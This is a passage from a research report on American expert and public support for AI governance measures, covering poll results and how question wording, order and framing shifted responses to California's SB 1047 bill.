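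From a list of possible red lines, 96% of the security specialists chose the very specific rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, which was already close to US policy. Fewer supported other rules that were at least as specific, such as a ban on autonomous cyber operations (67%) and a ban on lethal force without human authorisation (56%).

Experts mostly still agree when asked whether outsiders should check a company's work, whom the company should tell and whether it should stop in an extreme case. They agree less when a statement specifies the measure or the number of tiers, puts one actor in charge or makes them choose a legal form. Agreement is also weak on automatic penalties, with respondents exactly neutral (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict ban on release. Agreement therefore doesn't fall steadily as questions get more specific. The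 best evidence for this pattern comes from within the thresholds survey. The security specialists and the Delphi panel were different people answering different kinds of question, so their results can support the pattern but can't show how much any one detail reduces agreement.

Vague wording therefore explains only part of the earlier consensus, and the loss of support may affect the two communities unequally. Checking for exceeded thresholds before deployment scored 1.46, but checking before training scored only 0.46, the lowest of the six timing options. In the 2024 survey of risk measures, assessment before training was the measure that discrimination specialists favoured most relative to safety experts. Similarly, the red line on mass surveillance was the least popular among the security specialists, at 52%.

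## Which measures does the public support?

In recent American polls, large majorities support almost every measure they are asked about. Pollsters ask about broad measures, such as safety tests or a new federal agency, because few people have reason to hold a view on compute thresholds. Support is often much lower when people have to choose between a measure and an alternative than when they are only asked whether they approve of it.

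### Safety testing before release

*AI Safety Toplines* (2025), published by the campaign group Demand Progress, reports a survey of 2,000 adults on whether AI companies should "be required to prove their systems are safe before releasing them" to the public. Of those surveyed, 76% said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure.

Taken literally, a duty to prove that a model is safe is much heavier than a duty to test it. A company could test a model, publish worrying results and still comply with a rule that only required tests. Nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose model is safe, so a strict duty might stop releases altogether. Most respondents probably had something milder in mind, such as good evidence that a product won't hurt anyone.

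Support for plain testing is similar. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports that 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans backed mandatory safety tests before release in a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. The survey was conducted for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. The Future of Life Institute found that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment". That comparison is more informative than most because people know that a drug regulator can refuse approval. But a general-purpose model has no single use to test, unlike a drug in a trial for one condition.

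None of these questions specified which danger the tests should check for. But in the Demand Progress results, the question just before the one about proof was about weapons and blackmail, so some respondents may have been thinking of catastrophe.

### Independent assessment, and whom people trust with it

Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026 for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish "guardrails" for AI. Requiring companies to meet "independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development" was supported by 86% and opposed by 9%.

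However, "independent" here describes the standards, not whoever checks that a company meets them. A company could test its own model against a standard that outsiders wrote, so the 86% figure doesn't measure support for third-party audits. Working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership, Gallup asked more directly about testers and found majorities in favour of testing by independent experts.

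The day before Quinnipiac released its results, President Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments, in place of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Quinnipiac's respondents, however, had supported making assessments mandatory, and 74% of them had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% trusted those leaders a lot.

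Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most detailed recent figures on whom people would put in charge. Respondents picked the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI:

| Entity | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
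| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Respondents chose independent experts most often, but about half left them out even though they could pick three options. The question was also about regulating AI rather than testing it. Experts outside government can examine a model, but their findings can't stop its release unless a law gives them or someone else the power to block it. People who distrust both companies and the government may therefore be choosing the option that sounds most impartial, without having decided who would enforce the experts' findings.

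### A federal agency

Support for a new agency depends heavily on what pollsters ask. In a poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost, *Poll*, 2026). A July survey also found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for a government-designed test (Baeza Garcia, *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, 2026). But only a third of Navigator's respondents put a new agency among their three most trusted regulators.

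Part of this gap comes from the difference between approving an agency and picking it from a list. The word "bipartisan" probably contributes too, since few people object to it and supporters of each party can imagine an agency that their opponents don't control. Fox News found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. A voter can consistently think that a national regulator is necessary and expect it to do the job badly.

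Polls have produced opposite results on whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey conducted in February and March 2026 by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 52% said the federal government should "take the lead" on regulating AI, 15% chose state governments and 33% weren't sure. But according to *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by the campaign group Public Citizen, voters trust the states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one.

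Both results can be right because the questions differ. A person can distrust Congress and still think companies operating nationwide need national rules. People may also want federal rules without giving up state ones. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) lists pre-emption, in which Congress overrides the states' AI laws, as its weakest-performing proposal.

### The right to deal with a human

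In a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 US adults, more than 73% wanted a legal right to interact with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). Support held across party lines and among the people with the most positive views of AI. This right is more specific than most of the measures in these polls, and it clearly concerns present harms.

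A benefits office could let people talk to an employee and still let software decide who gets paid. Opinion is even more lopsided on whether a person should make the decision than on whether people should be able to talk to one. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make final decisions on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision, although 72% had used a major AI tool.

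These answers fit a wider pattern. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes and describes people as more supportive of AI that adds to human ability, as in medical diagnosis, than of AI that replaces human judgement.

### Slowing development

Most Americans (64%) think AI is moving too fast, and 8% think it is moving too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The figures come from a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, the University of Chicago's research organisation.

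Support for a complete stop is less clear. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do, 30% of respondents chose stopping development of powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. But in the Future of Life Institute (2025) poll, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

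The difference between the institute's poll and Quinnipiac's is more likely to arise because many people who would accept a pause prefer a slowdown when that is an option than because opinion changed, since it hardly moved in the industry's favour in the year between the polls. If so, the share of people who would accept a pause overstates how many want one, and the share who prefer a pause leaves out those who would tolerate it.

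Other questions combine several measures. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The proposal would pause advanced AI until a new regulator sets rules, and ban systems that surpass human thinking and can resist shutdown. More than two-thirds agreed, according to Common Dreams, but that figure doesn't show how many would support the pause without the ban.

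Many people who want caution on AI also want the United States to lead. In the Quinnipiac poll, reported by Claims Journal, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least half of the sample must have held both views (81 + 69 − 100). In a poll for Politico, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if the country might fall behind (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

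### Present harms and catastrophe

Sorting the items by the kind of harm they address shows little difference in support:

| Item | Support | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right to deal with a person (The Independent) | 73% | Present |
| Government should protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders) | about 80% | Present or near future |
| Government should keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders) | about 80% | Mostly catastrophe |
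| Guaranteed off switch (Cawley) | 88% of Democrats, 83% of Republicans | Catastrophe |
| Immediate pause until proven safe (Future of Life Institute) | 64% | Mostly catastrophe |
| Independent safety standards (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 86% | Either |
| Proof of safety before release (Demand Progress) | 76% | Either |

The two rows from AP-NORC make the fairest comparison, because the same people rated both goals on the same scale. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the workforce. At least six in ten must therefore have rated both goals that highly. Unlike some specialists, ordinary Americans don't seem to see the two goals as competing.

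But these are goals, which are easy to endorse. Keeping AI under human control might mean an off switch to one person and a human loan officer to another. Protecting workers could mean retraining, a tax on automation or a ban on driverless trucks.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. Human misuse includes catastrophes, such as a person using AI to start an epidemic, so this result doesn't show that people worry more about present harms than about catastrophe. Navigator's most common top concern, at 44%, was "safety and security", a category that combines everyday scams with dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. The safety community and the ethics community could therefore each cite that 44% as evidence that the public shares its priorities.

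### Differences by party and by AI use

The AI Policy Institute describes partisan differences as negligible. Other pollsters have found larger ones:

| Question | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests before release (Cawley) | 72% | not given | 72% |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 61% | 58% |
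| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 76% | not given | 54% |

The parties differ by 13 to 22 points on regulation in general and on the pace of AI, but not at all on safety tests. One reason may be that when people are asked what "the government" has done, they judge whoever is in office. Annenberg's latest figures come from June and July 2026, when the president was a Republican who opposed slowing AI. A question about safety tests doesn't bring up the president or ask whether people like regulation in general. In the AP-NORC survey, too, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise human control and protecting workers, though they disagreed more about minimising environmental harm and competing with other countries.

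The figures for independents are uncertain. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed only 157 of them in the summer, so the margin of error is about 10 points either way. For the spring survey, the center's topline puts the share of independents who said "too little" at 61%, while its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* puts it at 72%. The topline counts people who named no party as independents, which may explain some of the difference.

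People who use AI a lot are only slightly less supportive of regulation, and most still want more of it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 70% of light users and 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Navigator Research found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they loved the technology. Even among the small group in Annenberg's spring survey who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% thought the government had done too little.

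### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

An older survey of elected officials covered more of the ethics community's agenda. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in 2023, after it had. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, while among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%. Joe Biden was president in both years, so Democrats' greater support for regulation can't be only a reaction to a Republican administration.

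The officials also rated whether specific policies would be beneficial between 2025 and 2050. Stricter data privacy rules had 80% support, and retraining for workers had 76%. Regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair" had 72%, but only 52% supported auditing hiring systems for bias. The regulation item combines a word from each community's vocabulary and doesn't specify a check, while the audit item names the check, the type of system and the harm. This difference in wording may not explain the whole 20-point gap, because some officials may have thought that hiring software was a smaller problem.

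Only 24% of the officials surveyed thought a universal basic income would be beneficial, and 58% disagreed. More than half (52%) said they felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI. The public presumably knows no more than officials do, which is a reason to treat its views on particular measures as provisional.

### Outside the United States

Measures that most Americans support may not have majority support in other countries. Biały and colleagues found that attitudes vary with trust in institutions and with whether a country has a coherent AI policy. The US was the subject of 28% of the 251 studies they reviewed, followed by Germany with about 10% and the UK with 9%. Only 17 of the studies dealt with AI ethics and governance. Many people in any country may also have no view on a fairly technical rule, as in the UK survey on training data that O'Donovan and colleagues compared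 with their own.

### What opt-in panels and sponsors do to the figures

Annenberg and AP-NORC use panels recruited at random, but many commercial pollsters use opt-in panels, whose members take surveys online for money. Even after weighting, the people in these samples may well use AI more than the general public does.

Annenberg's figures suggest that if a panel consisted entirely of heavy AI users, 63% would say that the government had done too little, instead of 68%. A panel with too many AI users would therefore slightly understate support for regulation, so this bias can't explain why support is so high.

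Careless respondents are another problem, since some panel members click through a survey to collect the payment. Suppose 80% of attentive people favour a measure, and a tenth of the sample picks at random between "yes", "no" and "unsure". Measured support would be about 75%. If the careless tenth always clicked "yes", it would be 82%. Neither error turns a minority into a large majority. The error is proportionally larger for rare opinions, because random clicking would make an opinion held by 3% of attentive people look twice as common.

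Sponsors influence a poll by choosing what to ask and which results to publicise. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, voters in states with competitive Senate races chose between mandatory standards, no regulation and a ban; 81% preferred mandatory standards and 6% preferred no regulation. Because mandatory standards were the only option between the two extremes, both a cautious libertarian and someone who would settle for less than a ban may have chosen them. Some of these people might have answered differently if the poll had also offered voluntary standards.

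On general questions, though, sponsorship seems to make little difference. Annenberg, a university centre, found that 68% thought the government had done too little, and Navigator, which also publishes advice on political messaging, found that 66% wanted more regulation. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll favoured a careful approach to AI over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, though they agreed far less about who should regulate it. It is hard to think of a bias that would affect all these pollsters in the same direction and by the same amount. More caution is warranted when the only figure on a measure comes from a single sponsor, as with the off switch.

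### How much did the issue weigh with voters in 2026?

AI was becoming more important to voters before the November 2026 midterm elections, but most did not consider it a top priority. In Navigator's surveys, the share who put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in early October 2026. This was level with crime and taxes but well below inflation and the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%), and healthcare (41%).

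AI ranked even lower in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, coming last of 13 issues that people said they cared about (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was sponsored by a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. The result is more credible because the sponsor would have gained from showing that voters cared a great deal about AI.

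These rankings affect how to interpret a result from the same month, when 71% of voters in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. A voter who holds that preference but votes on grocery prices will still choose the candidate with the better position on grocery prices. The preference could decide a vote only when the candidates differ on AI and the voter sees little difference between them on everything else.

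It was also unclear which party stood to gain. Quinnipiac found that 42% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29% chose Republicans, while 13% volunteered that there was no difference. In the AP-NORC survey of all adults, 39% said that neither party could do a good job, and Democrats led by only two points, 23% to 21%. Many people with a weak preference seem to have chosen "neither" when the survey offered that option.

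Public opposition to data centres grew during the year. In Quinnipiac's late September poll, 72% said they would oppose a new one in their community, up from 65% in March. Annenberg recorded a rise in opposition from 49% to 61% between spring and summer, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI barely changed. Claims Journal reported that many candidates from both parties ran against AI expansion, amid anger about electricity prices and fear of job losses. A candidate could win votes on those grievances without taking any position on safety tests or audits. All these polls were taken before the election, so they show what voters said they cared about rather than what decided their votes.

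## How much does question wording change the result?

In summer 2024, two organisations on opposite sides of a fight over a Californian AI bill each polled the state's residents about it. One found them clearly in favour, and the other found them clearly against. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess catastrophic risks before release, take reasonable care to prevent them and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue careless developers. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. (SB 53 came a year later.)

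### Three descriptions of one bill

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, polled 1,000 Californians on 9 July. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% in favour of the bill and 20% against. A month later, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had the polling firm Bold Decision interview 1,005 likely voters. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported 28% in favour and 46% against.

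In September the institute's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a third version with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

| | AI Policy Institute, July | Chamber of Commerce, August | Colson and Ball, September |
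|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Companies must "conduct safety tests" and are liable for catastrophic harm if they were careless | Creates "a new California state regulatory agency" and fines "small startup companies" | Requires safety protocols, audits and certification; creates a state board; allows civil actions |
| Harms named | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | None | Cyberattacks, biological weapons |
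| Costs named | Less innovation, red tape, companies leaving, a burden on small and open-source developers | Fines of tens of millions of dollars, companies leaving, lost investment and jobs | Power concentrated in fewer companies, harm to open-source AI |
| Order of arguments | Supporters, then opponents | Opponents only | Opponents, then supporters |
| Neither for nor against | 22% "not sure" | 26% "neutral" | 13% |
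| **Net support** (for minus against) | **+39** | **−18** | **+37** |

Net support was 57 points higher in the institute's July poll than in the Chamber's, and sampling error could plausibly account for about ten of those points. The two-point difference between the July poll and the joint poll is small enough to be sampling error.

The Chamber's respondents read about an agency, fines and lost jobs, but not about safety tests or the disasters that the tests might prevent. Leaving out the case for the bill probably contributed more to their opposition than mentioning its drawbacks did. The institute also told its respondents that critics expected red tape and departing companies, and they still favoured the bill by 39 points.

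Supporters ran one-sided polls too. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), conducted in May for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, found 77% in favour. The description mentioned tests, safeguards, power cuts and biological weapons, but no objections. Economic Security Project Action, another of the bill's sponsors, had YouGov put almost the same text to voters across the country. Its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) found 78% in favour and 12% against, a net of +66. That net support is nearly 30 points higher than in the two polls that gave both sides' arguments and 84 points higher than in the Chamber's. These comparisons are rough because voters outside California may see the bill differently.

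USC's *State poll* (2024), conducted by academics at three Californian universities, reports that 57% of likely voters supported the bill in September and 15% opposed it, for net support of +42 points. This is some evidence that the institute's sponsorship didn't create the result of its own poll.

### Were the questions fair?

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the Chamber's wording "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". (A push poll is designed to change people's opinions under the guise of measuring them.) A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that the question was badly biased and that 46% opposition was surprisingly low. The Chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language, and pointed to the passages on financial penalties.

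The reference to an agency was fair, because the bill still provided for a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers when the Chamber's pollster was interviewing people. Wiener removed the division by amendment three days after the interviews ended. But the reference to small startups was misleading, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and versions of those models that somebody had spent more than $10 million adapting. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* said that misreadings like this had influenced the final amendments.

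The same strategist thought the institute's wording much fairer because it at least tried to present both sides, though its choice of arguments was debatable. The wording still favored supporters. Their argument was a sober warning about weapons, while opponents called the other side "fear mongering" and complained of needless red tape, which makes them sound less reasonable. The opening description also specified that companies would be liable only if they "did not take appropriate precautions", and few people want to defend such companies. AIPI acknowledged that earlier polls on the bill had drawn criticism and presented the joint poll as a response.

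Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, an account sympathetic to the bill's supporters, calls the joint poll an adversarial collaboration, meaning a study that opponents design together. This is a good safeguard against deliberate slant, but it doesn't guarantee that the question includes the most persuasive objections. Ball worried mainly that the bill would harm open-source AI and so concentrate power in a few companies. That is a serious argument, but a voter who has never heard of open-source AI may care more about jobs. The question also presented the supporters' arguments last.

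Later in the joint poll, after a longer set of arguments, 54% of respondents agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people and organisations on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. The supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 26 and then 15. Some of that fall may be because the later questions asked whose arguments people agreed with instead of whether they supported the bill.

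### Why the three polls are not an experiment

A pollster can measure the effect of wording with a split-sample experiment, which means randomly splitting one sample and giving each half a different version of the question while keeping everything else the same. The SB 1047 pollsters instead used separate samples. One interviewed Californians generally and two interviewed likely voters, over two months in which the bill itself changed.

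The polls' answer options also differed. "Neutral" may appeal to someone with mild or mixed feelings, while "not sure" suits someone who doesn't know. Among respondents who took a side, support was 75% in the July poll, 71% in the joint poll and 38% in the Chamber's, so the labels don't explain the reversal.

Results differed even between polls by the same organisation. In July, the AI Policy Institute found that 74% of respondents supported requiring safety measures for advanced AI and 73% supported an emergency shutdown capability. Less than four weeks later, it reported 83% and 82%, while overall support for the bill had risen from 59% to 65%. It's hard to think of an event that would have changed the minds of almost one in ten Californians about shutdown switches in that time, so a different mix of respondents or a change in the questionnaire seems more likely. Gaps of less than ten points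 between these polls are therefore poor evidence about wording, but the 57-point gap is too large to dismiss this way.

### Opinions people form on the spot

Most voters probably knew little about SB 1047 before a pollster described it to them. Survey researchers have known for decades that many people will give an opinion anyway. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the "Public Affairs Act", which didn't exist, and about a third took a position on it. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a real bill that hardly anyone had heard of. About 30% gave an opinion when the interviewer didn't offer "don't know" as an answer, but only about 10% did when it was offered.

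The institute's July poll shows a hint of the same behaviour. When asked how their state representatives should vote on SB 1047, 38% of respondents were not sure. Three questions later, the pollsters asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without a "not sure" option. This time 99% answered, and 60% chose "just right". So at least 37% of the sample (38 + 99 − 100) judged how strict the bill was after saying they were not sure how their representatives should vote on it.

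In the national YouGov poll, 10% were not sure whether they supported the bill. In the next question, respondents could only say that Newsom should sign it or reject it. The share in favour rose from 78% to 80% and the share against from 12% to 20%, so if nobody else changed their answer, most of the undecided people chose rejection. They may simply have been cautious about a bill they didn't understand.

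People who form an opinion during an interview have to base it on their general attitudes and whatever is in the question, so naming a particular danger can change the result a great deal. In January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and 33% chose domestic policy while 52% chose the war on terrorism. Naming "biological weapons" in a question about AI testing may have a similar effect. Support would probably be lower if the question described the tests as checks for "risks", though nobody tried this with SB 1047.

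Opinions formed this way are still somewhat informative. If people dislike powerful technology companies, or think dangerous products need testing, that will influence how they answer a question about any AI bill. This may be why the two polls that gave arguments from both sides agreed so closely, although Colson and Ball used different arguments in a different order.

Wording also seems to matter less for attitudes that people already hold. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five random-sample surveys of American attitudes to AI. Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned, while 37% took the middle option. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm while 34% said good. The net figures, −43 and −21, differ widely, but all five surveys were net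 negative. They show that Americans are worried about AI, but not what Americans would think of a particular bill once a campaign against it had begun.

### Agreeing with a statement, or choosing between two

Acquiescence is easiest to see when researchers reverse the statement. In the 1970s Schuman and Presser gave some respondents the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% agreed. Others read that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and about 57% agreed. The statements contradict each other, so the two shares should total at most 100%, but they total 117%. A third group had to choose between the two explanations, and 46% blamed individuals.

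The same population appears to blame individuals by 60 to 40 or social conditions by 54 to 46, depending on the question format. A researcher who used only the first statement would have found a comfortable majority for a view that most people rejected when they saw the alternative.

*Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* tested newer questions on false beliefs in the United States and China, and found that acquiescence (agreeing out of habit) inflated the apparent number of believers by up to 50%. The relative error is largest when few people hold a belief. If 10% believe something and another 5% agree out of habit, the survey reports 15%, which is 50% too high. If 80% support a governance measure, only the other 20% could agree out of habit, so acquiescence could inflate measured support by at most a quarter.

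Acquiescence, the habit of saying yes, can't explain the reversal on SB 1047. All three pollsters asked whether people supported or opposed the bill, so acquiescence would have raised support in each poll. It matters more in surveys that ask people to agree with statements or to say whether companies should "be required" to do something.

Offering alternatives removes that problem but creates another, because the answer then depends on which alternatives the pollster offers. The same three SB 1047 polls each asked whether California should take the lead:

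| Choice that respondents saw | For California acting | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Best addressed at state level, or at federal level (Chamber) | 25% | 51% |
| California should lead if Congress remains inactive, or only the federal government should act (Colson and Ball) | 47% | 34% |
| California should lead, or should avoid harsh regulations (institute) | 57% | 16% |

A respondent who would prefer a federal law, expects Congress to do nothing and dislikes harsh rules in general could side with California in the second row and against it in the other two. The Chamber's result fairly measures where people would ideally like AI policy made. But Newsom faced a different choice, because there was no comparable federal law to defer to.

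The format of a list can also change the result. A pollster can ask people to tick every item that applies, or to answer yes or no to each. Earlier studies had found that the two formats could give very different estimates, so Pew Research Center (2019) randomly assigned 4,581 adults to one or the other for a list of bad experiences, such as losing a home to foreclosure. People can skim a tick-list and miss items, but they have to consider each one to answer yes or no. An AI governance measure could therefore look less popular on a tick-list than in separate yes-or-no questions, even if support for it was the same.

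### What came before the question

In the classic 1948 experiment on question order, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters from other countries come and send back the news as they saw it. About 36% said yes when this question came first, compared with about 73% when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters. Most people wanted access for American reporters, and after saying so, they found it hard to deny the same access to communist reporters.

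The Chamber's pollster set up the SB 1047 question in a similar way. In the preceding question, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, a hardly credible forecast given that the state had about 18 million jobs at the time. Asked how important it was for California to lead the industry, four in five said it was very or somewhat important. Respondents then read that SB 1047 might drive investment and jobs away. Those who had just endorsed leadership in AI would have seemed inconsistent if they then backed a bill that might threaten it.

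Earlier questions can also raise support for regulation, as the one about weapons and blackmail may have done in the Demand Progress survey. Pollsters can reduce the problem by asking about the measure first, or by randomising the order so that the effects partly cancel out. Randomising won't help if every other question is about danger.

### Are experts immune?

Experts need less explanation in the question than the public does, because a specialist in AI audits, for example, already knows what an audit is. But experts may have no view on subjects outside their specialism, and the 2024 survey of risk measures asked everyone to rate measures against all four risks. In the thresholds survey, respondents could say they had no opinion, and many took no position on tiers, which is a good sign about the questionnaire.

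Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, tends to be weaker among people with more education. It can't be checked for in the 2023 lab survey because each of the 50 statements favoured some practice or restriction, so an expert inclined to agree would have raised every score. A few reversed statements, such as "AGI labs should be free to deploy models without an external audit", would have made a check possible. If 98% agreed that labs should commission audits and 10% also agreed with the reversed statement, at least 8% would have contradicted themselves. Abstract wording is a separate problem, because a person can sincerely agree with an abstract statement.

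Expertise does little to reduce the effect of wording. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues gave physicians statistics on surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the figures were survival rates (90% of patients survive the first month after surgery), 84% of the physicians preferred surgery, but only 50% did when the same figures were presented as death rates (10% die in the first month). These physicians understood percentages and were judging a medical question. AI specialists would probably also react differently to "labs may release a model once it passes its safety tests" and "labs must not release a model until it passes its safety tests".

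Order effects probably apply to experts too, especially in long questionnaires. An expert who has just agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment has some reason to agree that outsiders should check the assessment. The median respondent in 2023 answered a statement every fifteen seconds, and anyone working at that pace may also rely more on their previous answer than on thinking about the new statement.

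### Wording experiments on AI policy

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given each random half of a sample a different wording of the same AI governance measure, though several have done something similar.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. The proposals varied in their purpose (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), who developed them (government authorities or technology firms), and where they applied (nationally or internationally). Most of these variations concern content rather than wording, because a rule that companies write for themselves differs from one a government writes. The stated purpose comes closest to wording, because politicians could present much the same regulation as a safety measure or as a way to help the industry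 grow.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested whether describing AI in human-like terms changes people's views of it. Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet that described an AI system in either human-like or plain terms, and then answered again. The researchers added another packet, about severe risks to society, to check that a single reading session could change views at all. Because the survey questions stayed the same, this design can isolate the effect of what people read before a survey, such as news coverage, but not the effect of question wording.

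*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is unusual because it ran the same experiment on AI researchers and the public. Respondents imagined working at a technology company and believing that its largest model had developed subjective experience. The survey varied the description of safeguards and asked whether respondents supported the project. Adding safeguards changes the project itself, so a difference in support wouldn't necessarily be an effect of wording. But the design would work just as well with two descriptions of the same audit, and would then show whether wording sways experts less than the public.

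Such an experiment would be cheap. With 1,000 respondents split into two halves, a pollster would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine points in support. The institute's and the Chamber's polls differed by 31 points on support for SB 1047, and a pollster could probably detect a difference that large with about 40 people in each half.

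## Does support survive counter-arguments and trade-offs?

People can approve of a measure in a poll because they haven't heard the arguments against it, or because approving doesn't require them to give anything up. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation addressed the first problem by showing respondents arguments on both sides before asking for a decision. The political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg partly addressed the second by making people choose between rival proposals.

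### Ten arguments, then a decision

The Maryland program calls its method a policymaking simulation, because respondents get a briefing and weigh arguments before they decide, roughly as a legislator would. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 3,610 registered voters went through these steps in February 2024:

1. They read an introduction to AI, which covered benefits such as new drugs and economic growth, and then dangers.
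2. They read that a government can act after a product has done harm, or try to prevent the harm in advance, as it does with new drugs.
3. They read the proposal. Any new AI program that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or food stamps, would have to pass tests before general use. The government, or a third party it had verified, would check the program for legal compliance, good practice, security and bias. A program that failed would not get approval.
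4. They read ten arguments, alternately for and against, and rated how convincing each one was.
5. They read the proposal again, rated how acceptable it was from 0 to 10, and said whether they favoured or opposed it.

This is much more specific than "companies should test models before release", because respondents knew who would run the tests, what they would cover and what would happen to a program that failed. The tests also addressed present harms rather than biological weapons or loss of control.

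The first argument in favour was that the government "shouldn't just react after the harm has been caused". The last argument against was that the proposal would "give Federal bureaucrats excessive power in shaping AI programs", because officials could write their political bias into the tests. According to the Program for Public Consultation, experts on each side reviewed the whole text to check that it was balanced and used the strongest arguments.

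### Convincing objections, steady support

The program repeated the exercise with 1,202 adults in summer 2025 and published the results in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The table shows how many people found each argument against pre-testing convincing, and how many favoured it anyway:

| Argument against pre-testing (shortened) | 2024 | 2025 |
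|---|---|---|
| Government should act only on clear evidence of a problem | 51% | 60% |
| Industry can develop its own tests faster | 59% | 64% |
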